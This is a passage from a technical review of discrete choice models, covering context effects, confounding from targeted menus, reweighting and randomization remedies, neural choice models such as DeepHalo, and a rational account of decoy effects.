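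These numbers looked odd, so Tomlinson and Benson tracked down the original description of the survey. The designers had deliberately offered each household vehicles similar to the one it said it planned to buy next, so people who wanted trucks saw more trucks. An influential earlier paper that used the data had not mentioned this. Tomlinson and Benson suggest looking for large positive diagonal entries to detect targeting, especially where whoever presents the options is supposed to be impartial.

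The transport surveys from San Francisco are a more important case, because researchers often use them to test models that go beyond IIA. Residents reported how they travelled to work or to the shops. Among 1,661 people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport to work, 72% drove alone. Among another 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. This violates regularity (p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁹), so mixed tastes alone can't explain it, but it is hard to see why having the option to cycle would make driving more attractive.

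The menus are the more likely explanation. Researchers had inferred them from other survey answers, counting walking as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. Each menu therefore contained a good deal of information about the person.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested this by adding covariates, which are recorded facts about the choosers. If the context effects were real, adding them should still improve the fit of a model that includes covariates. The table shows how much the log-likelihood rose when they added context effects to models without and with covariates. They used Seshadri and colleagues' model for San Francisco and the LCL for Expedia.

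| Dataset | Gain from context, no covariates | Gain from context, with covariates | p, with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, work | 85 | 20 | 0.08 |
| San Francisco, shopping | 96 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Expedia | 2,345 | 2,294 | < 10⁻¹⁰ |

Without covariates, all three gains are highly significant. Adding covariates removes about three quarters of the gain in the first San Francisco survey and 70% in the second, and what remains is not significant in either. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that confounding is the more likely source of the IIA violations. The test can't rule out a real context effect, however, because the menus came from answers to the same survey. People with similar covariates therefore tend to have similar menus, which leaves little variation for detecting such an effect.

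For Expedia, the gain hardly changes. But the covariates are details of the search, such as the length of the stay and the number of children, which don't describe a traveller's taste in hotels very well. The remaining gain might come from real context effects or differences in taste that the covariates miss.

### Reweighting the choices

If the covariates explain who saw which menu better than they explain tastes, an analyst can use them to correct for differences in who saw each menu, through inverse probability weighting. This method is common in medical research, where sicker patients may be more likely to receive a treatment. In choice data, the menu corresponds to the treatment.

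1. Estimate the probability Pr(C | z) that a person with covariates z would see menu C.
2. Give each choice a weight of 1/Pr(C | z), so that choices from menus the person was unlikely to see count for more.
3. Fit the choice model by maximising the weighted log-likelihood.

In the pet example, suppose the analyst knows who is a cat person. A cat person sees the menu without a fish with probability 3/4, so each of the 60 who saw it gets a weight of 4/3, and together they count as 80. Each of the 60 dog people who saw it gets a weight of 4, for a total of 240. These totals match the numbers of cat and dog people in the whole population, and the dog's weighted share is 5/8. The same calculation for the menu with a fish also gives 5/8, so the apparent effect of the fish disappears.

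Reweighting relies on two assumptions. The first, which Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set ignorability, is that among people with the same covariates, the menu is unrelated to taste. This is plausible if a recommender system builds the menus and the analyst has all the information the system used, but much less plausible if people assemble their own menus by browsing.

The second is positivity, which means that every person had some chance of seeing every menu in the data. The San Francisco menus break this rule because someone without a car never gets a menu that includes driving. The data therefore contain no choices from those menus by people without cars, and reweighting the data cannot make up for the missing choices.

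Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use comparisons between chatbot answers to show how much a lack of overlap matters. One group of raters judges helpfulness and mostly writes requests for help, while another judges harmlessness and mostly writes provocative prompts. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models tested predicted a group's preferences on the other type correctly just under 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the prompts became more mixed.

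For Expedia, there are far too many possible lists of hotels to estimate a probability for each one. Tomlinson and colleagues instead assumed that the average features of each list follow a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the details of the search. They then reweighted the bookings.

The weight on price became much less negative in all four models they fitted, with and without context effects and covariates. Their explanation is that travellers who see only hotels that suit them can take the cheapest, which makes them look more concerned about price than they are. On a random list, many of the cheap hotels would be unsuitable for other reasons, so location and star rating would matter more.

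The apparent effects of context on the price weight also shrank. Adding the context matrix improved the weighted log-likelihood by 1,883, compared with 2,345 before, so about four fifths of the gain remained. The remaining gain may not come from shifting weights, because reweighting recovers the average choices of the whole population, and a population with mixed tastes can still violate IIA. A mixed logit had already predicted hotel bookings much better than the LCL.

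The correction for targeting may also be incomplete. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) reports that travel sites rank hotels partly by how well they match a customer's past purchases, which the details of a single search don't reveal.

Tomlinson and colleagues also report that reweighting improved the LCL's log-likelihood by about 52,000, far more than the differences between models. They take this as a sign that the corrected data agree better with utility maximisation. But the likelihoods before and after reweighting describe different mixes of menus. Choices from a random list with a few obviously bad hotels may be easier to predict than choices from a list of good ones, whether or not people's weights change.

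### Modelling the person

The other use of covariates is the one in the San Francisco comparison. Regression puts them into the utility itself, so the weights become

θ + A x_C + B z

where the matrix B says how the person's covariates z change each weight. In the pet example, this amounts to estimating separate preferences for cat people and dog people. Neither group's choices change when a fish appears, so the model finds no context effect.

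Regression gives each person's choice probabilities, whereas reweighting gives only the population's average. But regression requires the covariates to capture all the differences in taste that affect the choices, a condition Tomlinson and colleagues call preference ignorability. They consider this condition harder to meet, because a recommender system uses a limited set of facts, while a person's taste in hotels may depend on almost anything. Regression also requires the right formula for utility.

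An analyst can use both methods at once, and each keeps its guarantee if its own assumptions hold, but the estimates become noisier.

### Learning from the menus alone

Many datasets contain no covariates, but if the menus are targeted, they are evidence of what people like. Someone whose film recommendations are all romances probably prefers romances to dramas.

Tomlinson and colleagues turn this into a method. They make a table with a row for each person and a column for each option, and put a 1 wherever the option was on that person's menu. A clustering algorithm groups people with similar rows, and the analyst fits a separate logit to each group. The method assumes that people and options come in matching types and that people are more likely to see options of their own type. If that difference in likelihood is large enough, the algorithm can recover everyone's type with high probability.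 The resulting models can predict how the people in the dataset would choose from other menus, but not how new people would.

They tried this on purchases from an online shop, treating everything a customer viewed in one session as the menu. With two to ten clusters, the method fitted the purchases much better than random clusters did. It also beat a mixed logit with the same number of groups, which has to infer people's types from their purchases.

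That is good evidence that the menus carry information about taste, but the researchers had no random menus to test the predictions on. Clustering could also hide a real context effect. If seeing many romances made people like romance more, they would end up in the same cluster, and the model would treat the change as a permanent taste.

Wang's method doesn't require types. It assumes that the menu doesn't change anyone's ranking, then uses each person's choice to infer what they would pick from the menus other people were offered. Of the 320 people choosing pets, 200 picked the dog when a cat was available and 120 picked the cat. Everyone therefore revealed which of the two they preferred, so if the whole population chose from the menu of two, the dog's share would be 200/320, or 5/8. If everyone were also offered the fish, the 140 people who chose the dog from all three options would choose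 it again, but the 60 who chose it from the menu of two might prefer the fish. The dog's share would then be between 140/320 and 200/320, or 44% and 63%, so adding the fish can't raise it.

The calculation uses the number of people who saw each menu, which many datasets record but analysts usually discard. The bounds are not always this narrow, and they can't be used to test for context effects, because they are derived by assuming there are none.

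With data from several cities, exact answers are possible under stronger assumptions. Suppose a delivery app targets menus in the same way everywhere, and the chance of showing someone a menu depends only on what that person would choose from it. In each city, the fraction of people who see menu C and choose option i is then

γ(C, i) × (the share who would choose i if everyone saw C)

where γ(C, i) is the chance that the app shows C to someone who would pick i. Dividing the observed fractions by γ must give shares that add up to one. That provides one linear equation per city in the unknown values of 1/γ, so the analyst needs at least as many cities as options on the menu, and the cities must differ enough in taste. The assumption would fail if the app ran different experiments in different cities.

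Sometimes the menus are unknown, for instance because nobody recorded what a shop had in stock. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) develops a method for such data that allows the menus to depend on preferences in any way, provided that each menu has a minimum number of options.

### Assigning menus at random

The most reliable remedy is to assign menus at random, so that they don't depend on the person. Each menu then gets the same mix of people on average, and no covariates are needed. The sushi survey assigned menus at random, so targeting can't explain its context effect.

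Expedia ran a partial version in the field experiment that Ursu analysed, showing some travellers hotels in its usual order and others in random order. The cleaned data contained 166,036 searches, 31% of them with a random order. Ursu checked that this fraction stayed constant throughout the day and that the two groups of travellers had planned similar trips.

In both groups of the experiment, travellers were more likely to click on hotels near the top. With Expedia's order, they were also more likely to book a hotel near the top once they had clicked on it. With a random order, position had no effect on booking after a click, so the difference under Expedia's order came from Expedia placing suitable hotels higher. Ursu estimated the average effect of moving up one position at $2.64. Earlier estimates without randomization were as high as $35.

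Fitting the LCL only to the searches with randomly ordered results would remove some of the targeting. The menus would still not be fully random, because travellers chose where and when to go, and people who search for hotels in expensive cities may have different tastes from other travellers.

Fully randomizing the menus does not solve the problem of mixed tastes seen in the dessert example. To detect context effects in individuals, an experimenter has to give the same person several random menus and repeat them often enough to compare that person's odds from one menu to the next. The exception is when adding an option raises an existing option's share.

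## How much a linear model misses, and what flexible models add

Randomizing the menus and repeating them for each person deals with problems in the data, but it doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. The linear context logit (LCL) assumes that every weight changes linearly with the menu's average feature values, and people's weights may not. Researchers have built much more flexible models, many of them neural networks, and how much better they predict gives some idea of how much a linear model misses.

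The most flexible of all is the universal logit, which Daniel McFadden and colleagues introduced in 1977. It gives each option i a separate utility on every menu C:

Pr(i from C) = exp(u(i, C)) / (sum over j in C of exp(u(j, C)))

A model that gives each option i its own utility u(i, C) in each menu C can reproduce any choice probabilities, because u(i, C) can be set to the logarithm of Pr(i from C). It fits a diner who orders soup from menus with an even number of dishes and salad from the rest as well as it fits one with ordinary tastes, so a good fit doesn't explain the choices. Seshadri and colleagues call it "relatively uninteresting as a model". With n options it has (n − 2)·2^(n−1) + 1 free parameters, which is 17 for four options and about 9.4 million for 20, and choices from one menu don't help predict choices from another.

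### Splitting utility by interaction order

The universal logit becomes useful once its utilities are split into simple and complicated parts, as Richard Batsell and John Polking did in 1985:

u(i, C) = v_i(∅) + (sum over k of v_i({k})) + (sum over pairs k, l of v_i({k, l})) + …

Here k and l are other options on the menu. The term v_i(∅) is the utility that option i has regardless of its rivals. The term v_i({k}) is what the presence of k adds to it, and v_i({k, l}) is what k and l add jointly, beyond what each adds separately. The interaction order is the number of other options in the largest group that needs its own term. A fixed-weight model has order zero. (Seshadri and colleagues also count option i itself, so their "second order" is order one here.)

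In these terms, *DeepHalo* describes the attraction effect as a positive v_i({k}), where k is the decoy, and the similarity effect as a negative one. The compromise effect is a positive v_i({k, l}), because an option is in the middle only if there are other options on both sides of it.

A made-up market for four soft drinks shows how the split works. Half the customers want a cola and half don't. Those who want a cola nearly always take Pepsi over Coke, and the others take 7-Up over Sprite nine times out of ten. The table gives the market shares on the four menus that contain both Coke and 7-Up.

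| Menu | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up | Sprite | Log-odds of Coke over 7-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up | 49% | 1% | 50% | – | −3.912 |
| Coke, 7-Up, Sprite | – | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.105 |
| All four | 49% | 1% | 45% | 5% | −3.807 |

Adding Pepsi changes the log-odds by −3.912 and adding Sprite changes them by 0.105. Adding both changes them by −3.807, exactly the sum, so Pepsi and Sprite have no joint effect. The same holds for the other five pairs of drinks, so the whole market has an interaction order of one.

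A model of order one is not enough when there are three colas. If cola drinkers like all colas equally, the odds of choosing a particular cola over 7-Up are even when it is the only cola, 1 to 2 when there are two, and 1 to 3 when there are three. In a model of order one, each extra cola multiplies the odds by the same factor. The second cola halves them, so the model predicts odds of 1 to 4 with three colas. Correcting this to 1 to 3 requires a joint term of log(4/3), or 0.29.

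Pooling groups with fixed tastes is enough to produce these effects, as with the sweet desserts. An interaction term describes how choices vary from menu to menu, whatever the reason.

### Models built on pairs

The context-dependent random utility model of Seshadri and colleagues keeps only the terms of order zero and one. That leaves n(n − 1) − 1 parameters for n options, or 379 for 20 options. A low-rank version needs fewer. It gives each option x two short vectors, t_x for how other options affect x and c_x for how x affects them. The effect of z on x is then c_z·t_x.

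*A Customer Choice Model with HALO Effect* (Yousefi Maragheh and Chronopoulou, 2018) had proposed a similar extension of the logit, which fitted hotel bookings better than fixed utilities when the data were rich enough. *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention* (Ko and Li, 2023) showed that the low-rank version is equivalent to a neural network with a single self-attention head. Self-attention, the main component of today's language models, updates each item in a list by adding contributions from the other items, and learns how large those contributions should be.

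These models attach their parameters to particular options, so they can't predict anything about an option missing from the data. The LCL can, because it calculates the effect of option j on option i from their features, as x_i·A x_j divided by the number of options. Because of this division, adding another option to the menu shrinks j's effect, so, strictly speaking, the LCL has an interaction order of one only across menus of the same size.

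Bower and Balzano also use features, but they let people ignore some of them. When comparing options i and j, a person looks only at the t features on which the two differ most:

log-odds of i over j = sum over those t features of w_k·(x_ik − x_jk)

Suppose t is 1, all weights are 1, and the options are a = (2, 1, 0), b = (0, 2, 1) and c = (1, 0, 2). Options a and b differ most on the first feature, where a leads by 2. Options b and c differ most on the second, where b leads by 2, and options c and a differ most on the third, where c leads by 2. The person therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 88%, even though the three options are equally good when every feature counts.

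Bower and Balzano give an example from real judgements of district shapes. Everyone judged district A more compact than B, and 67% judged B more compact than C, but only 70% judged A more compact than C. The Bradley–Terry model with fixed utilities would require A's lead over C to be larger than its lead over B.

In the general notation, F(C) here removes the weight of every feature that doesn't stand out. Fitting w is a convex problem, as easy as fitting an ordinary logit, but only because the analyst decides beforehand how to select the features. Which features get selected depends on the units. Measuring price in cents instead of dollars makes price differences look a hundred times larger and could push every other feature out of the comparison.

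### From pairs to whole menus

*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) uses neural networks to learn how the menu affects choices instead of assuming a formula. It proposes two designs built to select any number of options from a menu, and both also work for single choices.

FETA, short for "first evaluate, then aggregate", scores an option by adding two parts:

U(i, C) = U₀(x_i) + average over the other options j of U₁(x_i, x_j)

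In FETA, one network learns U₀, the score of an option by itself, and another learns U₁, the effect of option j on option i. Like the LCL, FETA handles the other options one at a time, but U₁ can be any function of the two options' features.

FATE, "first aggregate, then evaluate", reverses the steps. A network φ converts each option into a vector, the model averages these vectors over the menu, and a second network scores each option using the average. Suppose φ turns options a, b, c and d into the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 2 for the menu of a, b and c, and 3 for the menu of a, b and d. If the second network scores a higher than b when the average is 2 but lower when it is 3, replacing c with d reverses the preference between a and b.

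The LCL is a special case of FATE in which φ leaves the features unchanged and the score is (θ + A x_C)·x_i. Allowing any function of the average makes FATE far more flexible, but its score then mixes the effects of single options, pairs and larger groups. The same happens in Transformer Choice Net (TCNet), which passes the whole menu through several steps of attention.

The network in *DeepHalo*, which is also called DeepHalo, keeps the orders separate by building them up in layers:

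1. A network χ converts the features of each option into a vector z_i⁰, without using the rest of the menu.
2. The first layer averages these vectors over the menu and reduces the average to a few summary numbers, Z₁ to Z_H.
3. It updates each option's vector by adding the average over h of Z_h·φ_h(z_i⁰), where each φ_h is another small network.
4. The next layer summarises the updated vectors in the same way, but again multiplies the summaries by functions of the original z_i⁰.
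5. After the last layer, the utility of each option is a weighted sum of the entries of its vector.

Take a single feature and a single summary number, and let χ leave the feature unchanged. Suppose the first layer multiplies it by a and the second by b, and let m be the menu's average. After one layer, option i has the value

x_i + m·a·x_i = (1 + a·m)·x_i

which is an LCL with a base weight of 1 and a context entry of a. The average of these values is m + a·m², so after the second layer the option has the value

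(1 + (a + b)·m + a·b·m²)·x_i

The weight on the feature now follows a curve. The second layer allows pairs of options to have a joint effect, because m² contains products of the features of two options. Each further layer raises the highest possible interaction order by one, so a menu of 38 hotels would need 37 layers to cover every order. A variant that squares its values doubles the order with each layer and needs only seven.

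*DeepHalo* tests how much depth matters by fitting networks to random choice probabilities for every 15-option menu that can be drawn from 20 options. With about 200,000 parameters, the typical error in the fitted probabilities was 0.043 with three layers and 0.020 with five. Increasing the three-layer network to 500,000 parameters barely reduced the error. Depth therefore matters if high-order effects exist. But because the probabilities were random, the test also shows how closely such a network can fit data with no underlying pattern.

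### Menus with the same average

One menu has prices of $10, $20 and $30, and another has prices of $19, $20 and $21. Both average $20, so an LCL with price as its only feature must put the same weight on price in both. The range theories of focusing and relative thinking both predict different weights on price in the two menus, but in opposite directions.

This case has also come up in real research. Bondi and colleagues' two menus of work contracts had equal averages, so no values of θ and A can produce the difference they found.

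Adding the square of each feature to the LCL lets the weight on price differ between the two menus, because the average squared price is 467 on the first and 401 on the second. But doubling the number of features nearly quadruples the number of parameters, from 30 to 110 for an LCL that starts with five features. An analyst who only needs the menu's spread to affect the original weights can instead add a second matrix that multiplies the menu's variances, for a total of 55 parameters. Fitting either version is still a convex problem.

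Estimating the extra parameters also requires more varied data. If menus with low prices always have a narrow price range and menus with high prices always have a wide one, nobody can tell whether the level of prices or their range shifts the weights.

### The option in the middle

The compromise effect exposes a limit that no choice of F(C) can remove. The LCL can never give the middle one of three evenly spaced options, such as the cars at $20,000, $25,000 and $30,000, more than a third of the choices. Neither can any other logit in which utility is linear in the features. The proof takes two lines:

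u₂ = (u₁ + u₃)/2, so exp(u₂) = √(exp(u₁)·exp(u₃)) ≤ (exp(u₁) + exp(u₃))/2

Pr(2) = exp(u₂) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃)) ≤ exp(u₂) / (3·exp(u₂)) = 1/3

The first line uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The weights don't appear in the resulting limit of one third, so the limit holds however they depend on the menu. It also holds when several sets of weights are mixed, because an average of shares that are each at most a third is itself at most a third. The limit therefore applies to the mixed logit and the decomposed linear context logit (DLCL).

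With uneven spacing, the limit rises to 36% for an option a quarter of the way from one end to the other, and it approaches 50% as the option gets closer to the end. The televisions in Simonson's compromise experiment were a quarter of the way along in price, and they took 51% and 48% of the choices when they were the middle option. If their quality rose in step with price, no model of this kind could match those shares.

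More generally, if an option's features are a weighted average of the other options' features, its utility can't be higher than the best of theirs, so it can't get more than half the choices. In *Consideration Circuits*, Xiao and Jia (2026) chain several logits together and prove that even the chain can't make such an option's probability approach one.

Linearity causes a similar problem in a model that uses ranks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) studies a rule in which an option earns points for its rank on each feature, and people pay more attention to some features than to others. With three options and two features, each extreme option earns 3 points on one feature and 1 on the other, while the compromise earns 2 on both. However people divide their attention, the compromise's total is halfway between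 the extremes' totals, so it can never be the most popular. The rule can still produce an attraction effect, because a decoy raises the rank of the option that dominates it.

Squared features solve this problem too, and in the LCL they do so quite neatly. Measure the cars' position on the line in steps of $5,000 from the $25,000 car, and call it x. Set the weight on x² to −1 and let the weight on x be 2m, where m is the menu's average. The utility is then

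2m·x − x² = m² − (x − m)²

which is highest for the car closest to the middle of whatever menu is on offer. With the three cars above, the $25,000 one gets 58% of the choices. If the menu changes to $25,000, $30,000 and $35,000, its share drops to 21% and the $30,000 car gets 58%. A fixed weight on x² without the context entry would only describe someone who always wants a $25,000 car.

If only two cars are on offer, both are equally far from their average, so the person is indifferent between them. Pairwise choices would therefore not reveal this person's taste for compromise.

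DeepHalo avoids the limit without help from the analyst, because χ can transform the features nonlinearly before any other step. The disadvantage is that the analyst doesn't know which transformations the model has learned.

### How much better the flexible models predict

*DeepHalo* compares models by their average negative log-likelihood on held-out choices. On Expedia hotel bookings, this loss was 2.6244 with fixed weights, 2.5601 with the DLCL and 2.5263 with DeepHalo. The typical probability of the hotel people booked was 7.2%, 7.7% and 8.0%, respectively. For choices between walking, cycling, driving and public transport in London, the losses were 0.8643, 0.6977 and 0.6430, equivalent to probabilities of 42%, 50% and 53%.

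The DLCL achieves about two thirds of DeepHalo's improvement over a fixed-weight model on the Expedia data, and about three quarters on the London data. Because the DLCL is a mixture model, some of its improvement may come from allowing for groups with different tastes, so neither fraction can be read as the share of context effects that is linear.

Another part may come from differences between travellers. In the London data, 17 features are the same for every option on a menu, including the traveller's age and how many cars they own. In a conditional logit with one weight per feature, these add the same amount to every option's utility and cancel out. They don't cancel out in the DLCL, because the menu's average age is the traveller's age, and the context matrix can use it to change the weight on cost. The matrix then adjusts for personal details as an ordinary regression would, and an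 apparent context effect may be a difference between, say, pensioners and students. A fairer benchmark would be a logit whose weights depend on these details but not on the other options.

*DeepHalo* reports averages over five runs for models including a plain neural network. This network can combine age with cost, but it scores each option without using the rest of the menu.

| Model | Score depends on the other options | Loss, Expedia | Loss, London |
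|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No | 2.6245 | 0.8637 |
| Plain neural network | No | 2.5805 | 0.6870 |
| DLCL | Yes | 2.5621 | 0.6988 |
| FATE | Yes | 2.5548 | 0.6619 |
| TCNet | Yes | 2.5343 | 0.6577 |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 2.5288 | 0.6407 |

The plain network captures nearly half of DeepHalo's improvement on Expedia and almost four fifths in London. It is the cleanest benchmark in the comparison. *DeepHalo* also lists the networks TasteNet and RUMnet as ignoring context, but the versions it tested let the options on a menu affect one another's scores. One averages the features of the whole menu to describe the user, and the other processes the options in order, updating its state as it goes.

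Context still seems to matter for prediction, since the three networks that use the whole menu outperform the plain network on both datasets. On Expedia, though, targeted menus could account for some of the difference.

### Testing on later searches

The ranking of models changes when the test choices come from a later period than the training choices. Xiao and Jia split hotel searches from the travel sites Expedia and Trivago this way. They also tested their own model, the consideration circuit, which imitates people who make a shortlist before they decide.

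In the smallest circuit, two logits with different weights each assign choice probabilities to every option on the menu. Each outputs the average of the options' features, weighted by those probabilities. A third logit then chooses between the two averages, and its probabilities set how much weight each of the first two logits gets in the final choice. In one example, logit A favours option 1, logit B favours option 2, and each option gets half the choices. When a decoy worse than option 2 is added, it gets about 12% of logit A's choices. This lowers the utility of A's average, so the third logit gives B more weight, and option 2's share rises from 50% to 60%. The circuit therefore violates regularity, even though each logit's weights are fixed.

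| Model | Parameters | Loss, Expedia | Loss, Trivago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 8 | 2.6574 | 2.6400 |
| Groups with different fixed weights | 64 | 2.6153 | 2.4631 |
| Consideration circuit with 63 logits | 503 | 2.5983 | 2.4331 |
| TCNet | 20,000 or 37,000 | 2.6911 | 2.4101 |
| DeepHalo | 201,000 | 2.9592 | 2.4140 |

On Trivago, the large networks predicted best. On Expedia, they predicted worse than a model with eight fixed weights, and DeepHalo's results varied widely between runs. This is probably because Expedia's searches changed more over time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.84 at telling earlier Expedia searches from later ones, but only 0.56 for Trivago. The networks' size alone doesn't explain their poor results on Expedia, because DeepHalo and TCNet still predicted worse than the fixed weights after Xiao and Jia cut them to about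 1,600 parameters.

A shop that uses last year's clicks to rank this year's products faces the harder version of this test. A smaller model may well be the better choice for that shop, even if a larger one predicts better when the analyst shuffles the data before splitting it.

The row for groups with different fixed weights also shows that most of the improvement doesn't require context effects. No group's weights depend on the menu, yet this model achieves 77% of the gain from replacing fixed weights with TCNet on Trivago, and 71% of the gain from replacing them with the circuit on Expedia.

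### How many options act jointly

The LCL and other pairwise models miss high-order interactions entirely. *DeepHalo* tests whether these interactions matter in practice on SFOshop, the San Francisco survey of how people travel to the shops, which has eight ways of travelling and no features. A DeepHalo limited to second-order interactions had a training loss of 1.5339, compared with 1.5331 for one that allowed every order. The difference is tiny even on the training data, where extra flexibility tends to help most, so joint effects of three or more options add almost nothing here.

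An analyst might hope to get the same simplicity from an unrestricted network by splitting up its utilities afterwards. The terms of the decomposition follow from the utilities on smaller menus. For example,

v_i({k}) = u(i, {i, k}) − u(i, {i})

v_i({k, l}) = u(i, {i, k, l}) − u(i, {i, k}) − u(i, {i, l}) + u(i, {i})

*DeepHalo* tests an ordinary network of the same size by calculating all these terms for it and deleting those above a certain order. One test used simulated choices with no interactions above order two, and the other used SFOshop.

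| Model | Loss, simulated choices | Loss, SFOshop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, orders up to 2 kept | 0.7643 | 1.6065 |
| Orders up to 3 kept | 1.6429 | 1.6168 |
| Orders up to 5 kept | 0.6719 | 1.5806 |
| Orders up to 7 kept | 0.1502 | 1.5340 |
| Orders up to 9 kept | 0.0910 | – |
| DeepHalo, limited to order 2 from the start | 0.0922 | 1.5339 |

The ordinary network fits the simulated choices well only when it keeps nearly all its terms, even though pairwise terms would have been enough. Its training doesn't discourage large pairwise and higher-order effects that mostly cancel, so deleting one without the other makes the fit worse. The pairwise terms of an unrestricted network therefore can't be taken as the pairwise effects in the data. To estimate those effects, the network has to be limited to pairwise terms before it is fitted.

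SFOshop is a weak basis for conclusions about people, because its context effects probably arise from different people having different travel options. The effects may also be much smaller than *DeepHalo* suggests. *DeepHalo* reports a test loss of 1.7262 for fixed utilities, 1.5686 for a pairwise model and 1.5263 for its own model. Xiao and Jia report almost the same loss for a pairwise model, 1.5708, but only 1.5887 for fixed utilities.

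The two studies split the data differently, but that would hardly affect one model so much and the other so little. A fixed-utility logit for eight options has seven free parameters and a single best fit, so *DeepHalo* most likely stopped training it too early. The same discrepancy appears in the survey of journeys to work. Tomlinson and colleagues' results also suggest a small effect, since their log-likelihood gain of 96 for shopping trips is about 0.03 per choice. On these figures, allowing pairwise effects lowers the loss by 0.02 or 0.03, rather than 0.16.

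### What an analyst can read from each model

Authors describe many of these models as interpretable, but they mean different things by it.

| Model | What an analyst can read | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LCL | How each average changes each weight | Overlapping features can produce large entries that cancel |
| Context-dependent random utility model | How each option helps or hurts each other option | Covers only the options in the data |
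| Bower and Balzano's model | One weight for each feature | The analyst decides which features stand out |
| FETA | How an option with given features affects another | Gives no weights on features |
| FATE and TCNet | Predicted choices | Effects of all orders are mixed together |
| Consideration circuit | The weights in each logit | Choices depend on dozens of logits at once |
| DeepHalo | How other options change the odds between two | Requires predictions for smaller menus |

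*Better Capturing Interactions Between Products in Retail* (2026) takes an approach similar to the context-dependent random utility model, at the scale of a supermarket chain. Its network learns vectors for products, shops and baskets from purchase receipts. The aim is to show managers planning promotions which products affect one another's sales, and effects between particular products are more useful for this than weights on features.

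Effects of this kind don't fully show what a customer values. In the soft drink market, adding Pepsi changes the log-odds of choosing Coke over 7-Up by −3.912. Choices show only this relative effect, not whether Pepsi makes Coke less attractive or 7-Up more attractive.

Calculating a relative effect also requires the model to extrapolate beyond its data. Pepsi's effect on Coke and 7-Up comes from comparing a menu of all three drinks with a menu of just Coke and 7-Up. For hotels, the same calculation requires predictions for someone who sees only two or three hotels, although most people who search see many more. The joint effect of ten other hotels on the odds between two requires predictions for 1,024 menus. If few of those menus occurred in the data, the answer depends mostly on how the network extrapolates, and another network that predicts bookings equally well might give a different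 answer.

Examining a network on real menus is safer. The analyst can raise one hotel's price by $10, leave the rest of the page alone, and record how the odds of booking that hotel change. Under fixed weights, the log-odds against any other hotel change by the same amount on every menu. In the LCL, the change depends on the menu and includes a small effect from the change in the average price. In a network, the change can differ between two hotels on the same page, as in salience theory, so there may be no single weight on price to report even for one menu.

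## Recovering preferences through a model of how people compare options

Most of the models so far explain a changed choice by changed utilities or weights. But a person's choice may also change while their weights stay fixed, if they can only estimate how good each option is and use the other options on the menu to help with the estimate. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, showed that this is enough to produce decoy effects. If people do choose this way, an analyst who models the estimation correctly could recover weights that hold on every menu.

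### What a decoy reveals

Suppose someone has to choose between gamble A, which has the better chance of winning, and gamble B, which has the larger prize. The person can see which numbers are higher but can't multiply them. In the person's experience, every chance from 0 to 100% and every prize from $0 to $100 is equally common.

The higher of two random chances averages 67% and the lower averages 33%. The larger prize likewise averages $67 and the smaller $33. The person's best estimate is therefore about $22 for each gamble, which gives them no reason to prefer either one.

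The menu now includes a third gamble, D, which is worse than A on both features but has a better chance of winning than B. A has the highest chance of winning, followed by D and then B. Three random chances, sorted from highest to lowest, average 75%, 50% and 25%. B has the largest prize, followed by A and then D.

| Gamble | Average chance | Average prize | Estimated value, three on offer | Estimated value, two on offer |
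|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | $50 | $37.50 | $22.22 |
| B | 25% | $75 | $18.75 | $22.22 |
| D | 50% | $25 | $12.50 | – |

A is now clearly the better bet because the person has learned that its chance of winning is higher than that of two other options and that its prize isn't the smallest. The gambles and the person's liking for money haven't changed.

The same arithmetic gives a compromise effect. If the new gamble has a lower chance of winning and a larger prize than B, B is in the middle on both features. B's estimated value is then 50% of $50, or $25, compared with $18.75 for each of the others.

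In the full model, people also calculate each gamble's value directly, with some random error, and combine the calculation with the comparisons as a good statistician would. If the calculation is exact, the comparisons add nothing and the reversals disappear. The noisier the calculation, the more often choices reverse. In simulations by Howes and colleagues, choosers who used both the calculation and the comparisons earned more than those who used only one. They conclude that reversals are a sign that people get as much value as their limited abilities allow.

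They also give a simpler argument that needs only utilities. Suppose three options, A, B and D, have utilities drawn at random from the same distribution, so all six orderings are equally likely. B is above D in three of them, and in two of those three B is above A. Learning only that B beats D therefore raises the chance that B beats A from 1/2 to 2/3.

Both arguments require the options to arrive at random. A seller who wants to push gamble A can always put a worse version, D, beside it, however good or bad A is, so D's presence is then no evidence about A. People who respond to that decoy are applying a rule that works on random menus to a menu the seller chose.

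### How well this describes people

Howes and colleagues fitted the model to experiments by Douglas Wedell (1991), in which people chose between the same two gambles, A and B, twice, once with a decoy near A and once with a decoy near B. With three kinds of decoy, more people picked the gamble near the decoy both times than picked the other gamble both times, but this didn't happen with a control decoy that favoured neither gamble. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters, the model reproduced this pattern with a typical error of 1.2 percentage points. When they fitted it only to the rate at which people picked the gamble away from the decoy both times, it still predicted which decoys would have an effect, but overestimated the size of the effects.

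The account also explains why decoys should matter less when one option is much better, since even a rough calculation is then enough to identify it. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found this pattern in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, where the attraction effect persisted when the choice had consequences for the chooser but disappeared when the difference in expected value was large.

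The effect of deadlines is harder for the model to explain. Tight deadlines weaken the attraction and compromise effects, and the model reproduces this if haste makes people worse at comparing features. But haste presumably also makes them worse at calculating, which would strengthen the effects. Howes and colleagues kept the calculation noise fixed.

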